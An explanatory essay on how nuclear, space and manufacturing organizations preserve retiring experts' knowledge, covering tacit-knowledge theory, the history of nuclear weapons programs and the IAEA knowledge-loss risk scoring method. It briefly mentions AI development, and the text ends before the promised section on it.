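# Knowledge preservation programs in technical industries with aging workforces, and what they suggest for human control of AI development

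## What do organizations lose when experienced technical staff retire?

A knowledge preservation program is an employer's organized effort to keep what its long-serving technical staff know after they leave. Weapons laboratories, nuclear power companies, space agencies and manufacturers have set up such programs, usually when managers noticed that a large share of their engineers and technicians would retire within a few years of one another. Knowledge capture is a broader term for any organized attempt to record or pass on what experienced staff know before they leave.

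These employers ultimately want their current staff to be able to do the job to the required standard with the facilities they have. Recording what experts know does not guarantee this. A laboratory can have a vault of recorded interviews about a part and employ nobody who can make it. A similar gap between recorded knowledge and working ability could open in AI development as AI systems take over work that engineers used to do themselves. The last sections before the conclusion discuss this possibility.

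The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semiautonomous agency within the US Department of Energy. According to the Congressional Research Service, its main duties are maintaining the nuclear weapons stockpile, preventing proliferation, responding to nuclear emergencies, and supplying reactors and fuel to the Navy. Its federal staff oversee about 59,000 contractor employees at eight sites, including the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress.

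The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the United Nations system, inspects civil nuclear material and publishes guidance for nuclear organizations. It also teaches knowledge management, most recently at a joint school with the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP, 2025) that included sessions on critical knowledge and risk assessment.

NASA keeps an agency-wide database of lessons from past projects, the Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS). In July 2025, NASA expected its staff to fall from 18,000 to 14,000, according to Michigan Public's *Nearly 4,000 NASA employees opt to leave agency through deferred resignation program* (2025).

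### Why the experts leave together

Suppose a plant hires heavily around 1980, mostly people of about 25. It hires almost nobody between 1990 and 2010, then starts again. By 2020 its senior people are 65, its newcomers are 35 or younger, and hardly anyone is in between. The plant loses its most experienced people at about the same time, and it has no middle generation who learned from them and could teach the newcomers.

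The civil nuclear industry built most of the world's present plants in the 1970s and 1980s and then grew very little, as Tim Nadin wrote in Nuclear Engineering International, so its staff are generally older than those of other large industrial facilities. Many owners are now considering life extensions of up to 50 years or more, which would require them to replace much of the experienced workforce in a short time. The International Energy Agency reported in December 2025 that the nuclear workforce has 1.7 people approaching retirement for every young worker who enters, compared with 1.2 across the whole economy.

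The US weapons complex has the same age pattern for its own reasons. After the Cold War the laboratories and plants turned from making new warheads to maintaining old ones, and the country has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?*, a 2022 RAND Corporation study by Werber, Klotz and colleagues, describes the resulting "age bathtub" among federal staff: many people close to retirement, many with very little experience, and few in between. *Securing the Future*, McAllister's 2026 study for the Stimson Center, cites industry figures that show a similar mid-career dip among civil nuclear workers. That dip arose partly because many people with ten years' experience or less quit between 2020 and 2022.

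In 2005, about 37% of nuclear weapons workers with critical skills were at or near retirement age, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005). NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), which uses a different definition, shows a large and steady fall in the share of all weapons complex staff eligible to retire, from 33% in 2016 to 18.8% in 2023. The share fell mainly because the complex hired so many people. In 2023, over half the staff (33,412 people) had spent less than five years at their current site, a figure NNSA itself called startling. Some of them brought experience from elsewhere, but the problem has changed because a fairly small group of veterans now has to train a very large number of newcomers.

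Replacing experienced staff takes time, because people learn much of this work only by doing it. At NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes arming devices, microcircuits and other small weapon parts, employees needed five to ten years on the job to acquire some critical skills, according to Route Fifty's *Kansas City nuclear facility captures expert know-how*. An employer who waits until an expert gives notice to hire a replacement is years late. Werber and colleagues similarly criticized the weapons complex for leaning toward students in its recruiting when the agencies needed capable people within the next few years.

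New projects are the natural place to learn such skills, but for a long time there were few. *Knowledge management in the context of an ageing workforce* (2019), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, argues that the best way to pass knowledge to young people is to give them hard problems on new projects. Yet nuclear power's share of spending on energy research fell from 74% in 1974 to 19% in 2017. An organization with too few projects can also lose skills even if nobody retires. NNSA is restarting manufacturing processes that only its most experienced employees or retirees may ever have seen, and it notes that many of the people now leaving never took part in warhead production. They spent their careers maintaining existing weapons, so even skillful interviews with them will yield little about how to run a production line.

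Jessie Christiansen, chief scientist at the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute, told The Independent in July 2025 that NASA was "still trying to get back to the capabilities we had sixty years ago" for its return to the moon. Christiansen was reacting to that year's departures, which owed less to age than to a government offer of continued pay for staff who resigned. The American Institute of Physics found that 63% of NASA's departures in 2025 went through that program. At least 2,145 of the staff set to leave held senior grades, and more than half of those did core mission work such as science and human spaceflight, according to Politico reporting cited by Eos. Employers have years to prepare for an ordinary retirement but only months after an offer like this, and they can lose a mentor and the mentor's likely successor in the same week.

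Manufacturers know this pattern too, and can sometimes predict when it will occur. Japanese firms knew well in advance that the large postwar generation would begin to reach 60, then the usual retirement age, in 2007.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge can be stated in words, numbers or drawings, and learned without meeting the person who has it. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Teaching slides from ICTP call the two "know-that" and "know-how" and give riding a bicycle as an example of know-how.

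Changing a spark plug takes both written knowledge and skill learned through practice. The workshop manual gives the torque for tightening the plug. An experienced mechanic starts the plug by hand, feels within half a turn if it has gone in crooked, and backs it out before it ruins the thread. A novice who knows only the torque figure may tighten a cross-threaded plug to the specified torque.

Large organizations tend to preserve technical data such as torque figures. Janette Meacham, who leads knowledge management for the nuclear fuel cycle program at Sandia, said in Sandia Lab News' *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management* that laboratories and agencies are very good at saving reports. But reports don't capture the memory of a senior colleague who hears a difficult problem, recalls a similar one from 15 years ago, and warns about what went wrong then.

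However, the word "tacit" covers two rather different kinds of knowledge. Sandia's examples include the boss's opinion of why a competitor is doing well and the best way to work with an important customer, much of which could go into a memo but hasn't been written down. A mechanic's feel for a crooked thread is different, because someone who read a memo about it would still need a box of plugs and some practice. An hour's interview may well preserve the unwritten knowledge, but it is much less clear whether it can preserve manual skill. A program that labels both "tacit" can therefore report success in preserving the first kind while the second is lost.

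Specialists differ on how pessimistic to be about passing on expert knowledge. The NEA holds that the most highly qualified staff have knowledge that "cannot be stored in books or procedures". Ganesan and Roberts (2024), two knowledge management specialists at the IAEA, agree that tacit knowledge is difficult to transfer but add that well-organized documents help. Both views imply that new staff need to learn from experienced colleagues as well as from documents. They leave open how much of an expert's time good documents can save, which a manager with one expert and thirty recruits would most want to know.

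### What employers do, and how to tell whether it worked

Employers commonly respond in four ways. They record what experts know by interviewing them, filming a process or taping a workshop. They build lessons databases, searchable collections of what went right and wrong on earlier projects. They have newcomers work beside experts who mentor them, and sometimes the two share the same post for a while, which NNSA calls double billeting. They also keep retirees on, or bring them back, as advisers, trainers or contractors.

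Knowledge transfer efforts are not new, but many remain limited. Werber and colleagues found that those in the weapons complex were small in scale, and one of their interviewees complained that overlap between outgoing and incoming staff passes the knowledge to a single person. In a 2026 paper funded by NNSA, McAllister was still urging the agency, the Defense Department and the civil industry to each draw up a comprehensive strategy, which could include recorded interviews, a lessons databank and rehired retirees. In 2024 the American Nuclear Society relayed a Financial Times report that nuclear companies were trying to lure back thousands of retired engineers and older professionals. Mentoring is slow and reaches only one or two people, while a recording can reach anyone who opens it at almost no extra cost but doesn't let them practice under the expert's eye.

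Choosing between them would be easier if organizations measured results in the same way, and mostly they count whatever is easiest to count. The later sections therefore sort the evidence about each program into four levels, in rising strength:

1. Staff made records.
2. Staff used the records.
3. Successors performed the task.
4. The organization made the product again after a gap.

Counts of interviews, videos and database entries are the weakest measure of a knowledge preservation program. They show that someone collected the material, which has some value when an expert is about to leave for good. But even a full archive may go unused because new engineers have never heard of it, can't find the relevant hour among hundreds, or would rather ask a colleague.

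There is better evidence that staff use preserved knowledge. Sandia's collection of recordings on nuclear waste averaged about 2,000 visits a month from a program of 180 employees, or roughly eleven per person. The manager Tito Bonano said its purpose is to support "the licensing of a nuclear waste management facility", but the federal government had not yet begun work on a permanent disposal solution at the time, so nobody could yet know whether watching the recordings had prepared staff for the job.

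Seeing a successor do the task to the required standard, ideally with the expert out of the room, is much stronger evidence that the organization has kept the skill. But a trained person may still lack the plant or the materials. For example, weapon components need an alloy of depleted uranium and niobium, and in the early 2000s NNSA suspended the processes for making it because demand was low and it could reuse existing material. While the furnace at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee stood idle, even a well-trained operator could not have made the alloy in it. To return to full production, NNSA has had to restore the furnace, train operators, develop procedures, help the laboratories qualify the process, and look for new supplies of high-purity metal before the present stock runs out in about 2030. Y-12 has since restarted alloying.

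Making a product again after a gap tests an organization's people, documents, equipment and suppliers all at once, but few organizations ever do it. In October 2024, Los Alamos produced the W87-1 program's first stockpile-qualified plutonium pit, the core of a warhead. NNSA told Congress that this had reestablished "a previously dormant manufacturing capability". But an organization that succeeds after a long and expensive effort may have relearned the work rather than preserved it, as partly happened with Fogbank, a classified warhead material. Judging how much knowledge survived therefore requires considering the time and money the restart took, as well as the finished product.

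## Can technical skill be written down?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, thought that nobody could write down all of a technical skill. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of recognizing a face, since most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but almost none can explain how they do it.

Polanyi's earlier example of a cyclist is more useful here, because physicists know the rule that the cyclist follows. A rider who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve pushes the bicycle back up. At speed v and with a lean of angle θ, the rider stays balanced on a curve of radius

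r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a given lean, a rider who doubles the speed must steer a curve four times as wide. Few cyclists know this formula, and it wouldn't help them if they did, because nobody can work out a tangent while wobbling. So a written rule can be correct and still not give its reader the skill.

Polanyi also held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". According to the *Introduction* (2014) to a book on tacit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins makes the same point by saying that a string of symbols means nothing until someone interprets it. A dimension on an engineering drawing helps only a machinist who already knows how to read drawings and how closely a given lathe can hold that dimension. An archive is therefore useful only while the employer still has people skilled enough to read it.

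### Learning to build a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists who were trying to learn from one another how to build a TEA laser. The laser sends very short electrical pulses across carbon dioxide gas at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure electricity tends to jump across in a single arc, so the builders had to spread the discharge evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a TEA laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

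Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, then visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

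Personal contact didn't guarantee success. Laboratories often failed after a visit and had to go back or telephone again. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

Collins later explained one cause of these failures in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which shows how parts connect but not how far apart to put them, naturally put the capacitor on the bench, so the lead was longer. The longer lead had a higher inductance, meaning it resisted sudden changes in current more strongly, and the laser wouldn't work.

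This is good evidence that the articles of the time weren't enough, but weaker evidence that no article could be. Some authors held back details on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that they published enough to prove they had done the work but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group trying to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published before the group had finished. Collins also conceded that the laser suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that few of its scientists had learned the relevant skills as students.

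A second case suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to new fields. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge and stresses how much personal contact mattered.

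### Which kinds can a program reach?

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. An interview can capture it if the expert is willing and the interviewer knows what to ask. The length of the capacitor lead, for example, could have been given in one sentence of an article. Commoncog, a website about expertise, explains that people leave such things unsaid either because they don't know how to say them or because they don't want to. The laser builders also left things out because they sometimes didn't know what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found this impossibly hard. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates,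 and an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. An interviewer who recorded the first laboratory's advice would have preserved the mistaken impression that precision was necessary.

Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as a mechanic's feel for a crooked thread. A film can show the movement, but the newcomer still has to practice it. An employer can sometimes replace the skill with an instrument. But in one metal-bonding process at the US weapons plants, workers judged by eye when a surface was clean enough, and no instrument engineers tried did the job as well.

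Collective knowledge is what people know by belonging to a community, such as the unwritten rules of a language. A cyclist in traffic needs to know what drivers in that city expect, and a newcomer to a laboratory needs to know what colleagues there mean by "good enough". People learn this by taking part, so an employer can preserve it only by keeping a working group together and bringing newcomers into it. Gibson (2026) remarks in *Transforming learning*, a Los Alamos article, that nobody majors in nuclear weapons. Weapons laboratories are especially at risk of losing this knowledge because no university can teach the work in their place.

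Philosophers dispute whether a community can know anything beyond what its members know. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that the group has knowledge of its own. A manager would do much the same under either view, since newcomers have to work among experienced people, and one mentor who is about to leave can't replace them all.

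### Can an organization convert tacit knowledge?

Many corporate programs rest on a more hopeful theory. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that firms create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. People share tacit knowledge by working together (socialization), put it into words or models (externalization), combine those with other explicit knowledge (combination), and practice the result until it becomes second nature (internalization). Knowledge capture depends on externalization.

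Their best-known example is a home bread machine that Matsushita, a Japanese manufacturer, developed in the 1980s. Early prototypes made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. Tanaka described this to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and they added ribs inside the machine that had a similar effect on the dough. The redesigned machine made good bread and sold well.

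Haridimos Tsoukas, an organization theorist, argued in 2003 that Nonaka and Takeuchi had misread Polanyi. For Polanyi, tacit knowledge is what skilled people rely on while they attend to something else, so it shows in what they do and can't be put into statements. In 2007, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins reexamined the bread machine. They argued that the engineers had found a mechanical action that produced acceptable bread under controlled conditions, rather than moving the baker's skill into the machine, and that the people who designed and used the machine supplied the rest.

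The critics seem right about what happened to the baker's skill, but Matsushita still got the bread it wanted. An employer with a retiring expert may likewise be able to redesign the job so that it no longer needs the expert's skill. This works best when staff can try the product and see at once whether it is good. It is riskier when they can't, because the new method may differ from the old one in ways nobody notices.

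### Could a country forget how to build nuclear weapons?

Designers of nuclear weapons have been in that position since their countries stopped testing. A 1995 paper by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), used three bodies of evidence to examine whether the skills behind nuclear weapons could die out. They reasoned that widely copied explicit knowledge will survive almost anything, but tacit knowledge disappears if nobody practices it or passes it on.

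They began with the original wartime project. By early 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos understood the idea of an atomic bomb well, and many of them expected the rest to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that about three experienced theorists and a similar number of younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the practical engineering problems were much harder than the physicists had expected. This shows that physics alone was not enough, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, much of it could have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

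They then looked at the countries that followed. If documents were enough, a country that had them should have found the work straightforward.

| Program | Start to first test | What it had from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A detailed description obtained by spying, but no experienced people |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
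| France | 1955–1960 | No significant contact with earlier design teams |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Soviet training in nuclear engineering, but very little help with design |

Every country that followed the United States took longer than it had to build an atomic bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British hoped to avoid repeating the laboratory work. Their first plan, in 1944, was for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

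The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Britain had experienced people and the Soviet Union had only papers, yet Britain took a year longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff and that Britain had fewer resources for producing the nuclear material. Every country in the table had to produce this material while it designed the weapon, and nobody can tell from the record how long each job took. Khariton's testimony is stronger evidence, although a Soviet scientist had an obvious reason to play down the debt to spies. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that the apparent success of every first test outside the United States counts against the theory.

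MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers relied on large computer programs but didn't fully trust them. They counted a prediction as good if the measured result came within 25% of it, and they adjusted the programs to fit past tests. They described knowing when to believe the program as judgment. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the whole subject but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

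These designers had a motive to say so, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban looks worse if judgment depends on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favored a ban also thought judgment mattered, as did the computer specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that the programs were enough. This reply is fair, though not conclusive.

The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Staff recalled that people came to trust their calculations more during the pause, particularly as senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected the weapons, so their added confidence had been unjustified.

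MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a long enough halt, perhaps two generations, would leave nuclear weapons partly "uninvented". People could build them again, but would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy surviving drawings and parts. The loss would be only partial because everyone would still know that the weapons were possible, and civil nuclear power and conventional explosives work would keep some of the skills alive. MacKenzie and Spinardi also couldn't rule out a cruder design that needed less skill. Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, in which three newly qualified physicists worked from unclassified sources, dealt only with design on paper. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) applies the idea to states that want to disarm, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a process that also includes dismantling materials and institutions.

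### Sims's reply

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, answered this argument in 2007. MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated on designers and testing, but Sims pointed out that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties and that coordinating them is itself a skill. He used the term "transactional knowledge" for what people know through working with other specialties.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's paper describes work that depended on the skill of two groups. Weapon parts pick up small nicks and scratches at the plants, and scrapping every marked part would cost too much. So the plants reported each defect to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it was harmless. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. The arrangement needed plant staff who knew which scratches to report and designers who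 knew how far to rely on the report, so skill in one group was not enough.

Sims also argued that the laboratories gained skill as well as losing it after testing ended. Staff now regularly take weapons from the stockpile, examine them and decide whether the changes they find matter. This surveillance work has created tacit knowledge about how weapons age. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos said that the reliability of the stockpile ultimately depends on the expert judgment of their scientists, and the laboratories have trained a new generation of them without full tests.

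The two accounts give different advice about preserving knowledge, but both imply that an archive will save some effort without being enough. In the Soviet case, the stolen description let the team pursue fewer approaches at once, which saved them from dead ends even though they had to repeat the experiments. An employer could reasonably expect the same from a good archive. On Sims's account, though, an archive arranged by specialty would probably leave out how the specialties worked together, because no single expert would think of that as part of the job.

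They differ more over mentoring. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies that a laboratory should put each newcomer beside an experienced designer for five or ten years, on work that ends in a real trial. Sims's argument implies that even if every pair succeeded, the organization might still be unable to make the product, because nobody has practiced passing work between departments. The successors would need to carry a whole job through together while the veterans are still there to help.

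They disagree most sharply about gaps in practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that skill starts to fade when people stop doing the full task, including the final test. Sims argues that whether it fades depends on what people do in the meantime. NNSA's retiring maintenance staff, who lack production experience, fit a combination of the two views, since their work kept up the skills it used.

That leaves open whether people who have only maintained old weapons could judge a new design. The Reliable Replacement Warhead project of the 2000s raised this question because the laboratories were meant to certify a new warhead without a nuclear test. But without a test, nobody could have fully checked the laboratories' judgment. Better evidence comes from lost products that engineers could make again and try out, such as less secret counterparts to Fogbank in other industries.

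## How do nuclear organizations decide whose knowledge to save first?

Some newcomers need five to ten years beside an expert, so an employer with dozens of experts near retirement can't train a successor for each of them in time. The IAEA publishes a procedure for choosing whose knowledge to save first. Managers score each employee on how soon they may leave and on how hard they would be to replace. They multiply the two scores to get a knowledge-loss risk score, and put the most effort into preserving the knowledge of the people who score highest.

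### From one US utility to international guidance

The procedure came from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. TVA cut its staff from 53,000 in 1980 to under 13,400 in 2006 and hired very few entry-level workers. Kosilov (2011) recounts in *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* that TVA found about a third of its workforce could retire within five years. TVA's nuclear group, which runs the Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants, adopted the method in 2000, and the rest of the company followed by 2003.

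The IAEA started its knowledge management program after its member states passed a resolution on the subject in 2002. It published a report on passing knowledge to the next generation of nuclear workers (TECDOC-1399) in 2004 and one on knowledge management for plant operators (TECDOC-1510) in 2006. It also sent specialists on "assist visits" to advise individual plants, where managers wanted specific tools and often didn't know how to begin, according to Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues (2009), in *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations*. The agency set out a method for managing the risk of knowledge loss in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006). Ed Boyles had helped develop the method at TVA and worked on more than twenty IAEA projects after retiring.

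The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* updated that report in 2017, with scales, blank forms and five case studies. The agency's broader *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* (2022) advises organizations to build knowledge management into their ordinary business processes instead of saving one expert's knowledge at a time.

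The IAEA still teaches risk scoring. Its 2025 school with ICTP also covered how to map an organization's skills. ICTP advertised another school for 2026 that included the risk of knowledge loss, and the IAEA scheduled a one-week school at Texas A&M University for November 2026. The agency has also published the proceedings of its 2024 conference on the subject. One paper, by Carbol, Belmans and colleagues (2026, in *Nuclear knowledge management and human resources development*), describes two European radioactive waste programs that together involve almost 1,200 experts but only about 140 students.

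### How managers calculate the score

The first step is to rate every employee from 1 to 5 on two factors. The attrition risk factor depends on when the person will probably leave through retirement, transfer or resignation. The position risk factor depends on how critical and rare the person's knowledge is.

| Rating | Attrition risk factor: expected departure | Position risk factor: difficulty of replacement |
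|---|---|---|
| 5 | Within about two years | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; a successor needs 3–5 years |
| 4 | Within three years | Critical knowledge, with some documents or a few people at other sites who share it; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Within four years | Important knowledge that documents or colleagues on site also hold; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Within five years | Work that follows up-to-date procedures; less than a year |
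| 1 | Six years or more | Common knowledge; outside recruits need little training |

Kosilov describes two TVA specialists whose cases show why rarity matters. One was the only person in the company who could work out why a wire or cable had failed. The other analyzed vibration and stress in structures at all the nuclear sites, but two colleagues had most of the same expertise. Although both did important work, TVA had more to lose from the first specialist's departure.

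Managers then multiply the ratings:

total risk factor = attrition risk factor × position risk factor

The result lies between 1 and 25, and the IAEA divides it into four bands:

- **20–25:** act immediately, with a retention plan and due dates.
- **16–19:** draw up a staffing plan that settles how and when to replace the person.
- **10–15:** look ahead to how the organization will fill the post or cover the work.
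- **1–9:** recognize what the post does and decide whether it will need a replacement.

The second step is to find out exactly what each person in the top band knows, often through a trained interviewer, and choose a response. Managers can document the knowledge, train other staff, have a successor shadow the expert, hire someone, or share an expert with another site. They can also redesign the job with better equipment so that it no longer needs the expert, or accept the loss and stop offering the product or service. The IAEA advises them to weigh the cost, how long the knowledge will stay useful, and whether the expert wants to teach and the successor wants to learn. The third step is to review the scores and plans, preferably every year.

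The IAEA reprints a 2004 example plan from Sequoyah for a mechanical engineer who analyzed the plant's piping with software that no other plant used. The engineer scored 5 for attrition and 4 for position, which were multiplied to give 20. A graduate could become proficient in about six months but would need two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. So the supervisor chose a successor and a backup, and planned an outside course and a trial task under the engineer's direction. The engineer was also to assemble a library of handbooks and procedures.

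### Four invented employees

Suppose a plant has these four people:

| Employee | Situation | Attrition | Position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Diagnoses turbine faults by methods nobody has written down; retires in 18 months | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Baker | Maintains old control electronics that one engineer at another plant partly understands; retires in three and a half years | 3 | 4 | 12 |
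| Castro | Aged 40; the only person who understands the software that plans fuel movements; intends to stay | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Dunn | Runs the spare parts store from up-to-date procedures; retires in a year | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The plant should save Abbott's knowledge first. It should name a successor this month and have the two work together on real faults. But training a successor takes at least three years and Abbott will be gone in half that time, so the plant should also either ask Abbott to come back part-time or buy instruments that make the faults easier to diagnose.

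Castro has the lowest total, but Boyles and colleagues advise a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, because that person could be promoted or resign at any time. Castro could teach a colleague and document the software, or the plant could replace it with a commercial product.

Baker and Dunn are two points apart and in the same band, but they need different treatment. A new storekeeper can learn Dunn's job in less than a year, so the manager can hire at a normal pace and accept the loss of Dunn's personal shortcuts. Baker's successor may need four years, which is longer than Baker will stay, so the plant has to start now. The multiplied score doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't compare the time left with the time a successor needs. A manager can correct for that by subtracting the successor's training time from the time left.

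Castro's situation was typical at TVA. In 2007 the company scored about 11,800 positions, and only 12 (0.1%) scored 20 or more. Of the 48 positions with the highest position factor, nine were in the top band, while 30 scored only 5 because their holders weren't expected to leave for at least six years. Without the separate rule for unique knowledge, managers would have put those 30 people in the lowest band.

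An attrition factor based on age also can't predict a sudden wave of resignations. Many who took NASA's 2025 offer would have scored 1 a year earlier if they were far from retirement.

### How utilities have changed the method

Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management*, the South African utility's 2023 standard for its Koeberg nuclear plant, builds on the IAEA guide but changes the rule for who gets a plan. Managers place each person on a grid of five levels of criticality and five levels of uniqueness, which gives a position factor from 1 to 4. Eskom requires an interview and a plan for anyone with a total of at least 11 or a position factor of at least 3.

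The second condition makes the first unnecessary. A position factor of 2 gives a score of at most 10, so anyone who reaches 11 already has a position factor of at least 3. A person's retirement date therefore affects how quickly managers must act, but not whether they must. Of the four invented employees, Abbott, Baker and Castro would get plans and Dunn wouldn't, which seems right. The standard is slightly inconsistent, though. Someone with a position factor of 3 who intends to stay scores 3, which Eskom labels "acceptable", with no action required, although its own rule requires a plan. Eskom also applies the method to outside suppliers, whose staff may know things about the plant that Eskom's own employees don't.

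Staff at the South Ukraine plant concluded that holding a critical position is different from having unique knowledge. Reactor operators hold critical positions, but the plant had detailed procedures, reserve staff and systematic training for them. Losing specialists in electrical equipment, instruments and maintenance was a greater risk, because they worked with fewer clear procedures. TVA likewise found the greatest risk in specialized technical posts that involve solving problems. Kozloduy, in Bulgaria, also rates the position and the individual's own expertise separately, along with planned and unplanned resignation, and its software combines the ratings into a risk between 1% and 100%.

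### What the case studies prove

The IAEA's case studies report mostly how many experts each organization found and what it planned to do about them.

| Organization | Reported result |
|---|---|
| ČEZ, Czech Republic | About 80 holders of unique knowledge at each of two plants |
| Rosatom research institutes, Russia | More than 300 knowledge holders; nine multimedia training modules |
| Atomenergomash, Rosatom's machine-building division | Nearly 160 holders of unique and critical knowledge; more than 100 successors chosen |
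| Palo Verde, United States | Yearly scoring of all staff; 36 people at high risk in 2010 and 20 in 2013 |
| South Ukraine | 30 key experts in three departments of about 1,275 people |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 225 people checked; 58 needed action, five of them urgently |

Most of this evidence shows only that staff made records, which is the lowest level, and some doesn't show even that. A list of experts, for example, doesn't preserve what they know. Rosatom's nine modules do count as records. Atomenergomash went further by choosing successors and using master classes and mentoring, because its managers thought documents couldn't pass on the skills of master workers. But the number of successors doesn't show whether any of them can now do the work.

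Palo Verde began scoring its staff in 2009, when it was performing poorly and under pressure from regulators. By 2013 it had an "excellent" rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US industry's own evaluator. The scoring may not have caused the improvement, since managers trying to rescue a troubled plant change many things at once, and the case study has no comparison plant. The fall in high-risk staff after 2010 is also ambiguous, because an expert drops off the list either when a colleague has learned the work or when the expert retires without having taught anyone.

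TVA has some evidence for the third level, that successors performed the task. By 2009 its nuclear group had replaced 74% of its staff in ten years and was still operating its reactors, so the newcomers must have been able to do most of the work. But most of them probably learned through ordinary plant training. The scoring method was meant for the few dozen people whom that training couldn't replace, and the turnover figure doesn't show how their successors did. None of the cases reaches the fourth level, which would need something like a company building a reactor again after a long gap.

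The IAEA suggests that a program has succeeded if staff fulfill more than 80% of its retention plans. A plant could meet that target by holding the interviews and sending people on the courses, even if no successor could do the job. Most of the agency's other suggested measures are counts of interviews, reports and plans, although visits to a knowledge database would at least show that people use it. Boyles and colleagues had gone further in 2009, asking managers to check whether each plan achieved its goals and to track safety and human performance. The trial task in the Sequoyah plan would be a better test than any of these if the successor repeated it alone.

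Staff from four of the case-study organizations helped draft the 2017 guide, so they had some reason to present their programs favorably. But the IAEA concedes that "implementation is often a weak point", as do Boyles and colleagues.

### What the scores can miss

Managers score their own staff and tend to overrate good performers, even though an excellent engineer may be easy to replace and a mediocre one may be the only person who remembers how someone modified a pump in 1994. The IAEA recommends that the whole management team review the ratings together and lower those that reflect performance rather than rare knowledge. At Atomenergomash, a council of experts also checked the managers' choices.

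A review of this kind can correct an inflated score, but it is less likely to find an expert no manager has noticed. To find those experts, the IAEA suggests that employees rate their own knowledge, on a scale from things that several colleagues know and documents cover to things that nobody else in the industry knows. These ratings can also be wrong. According to the IAEA, some experts fear losing their status or their job if they share what they know, and others don't believe they know anything valuable. Managers should probably use both methods and look closely at anyone the two methods rate differently.

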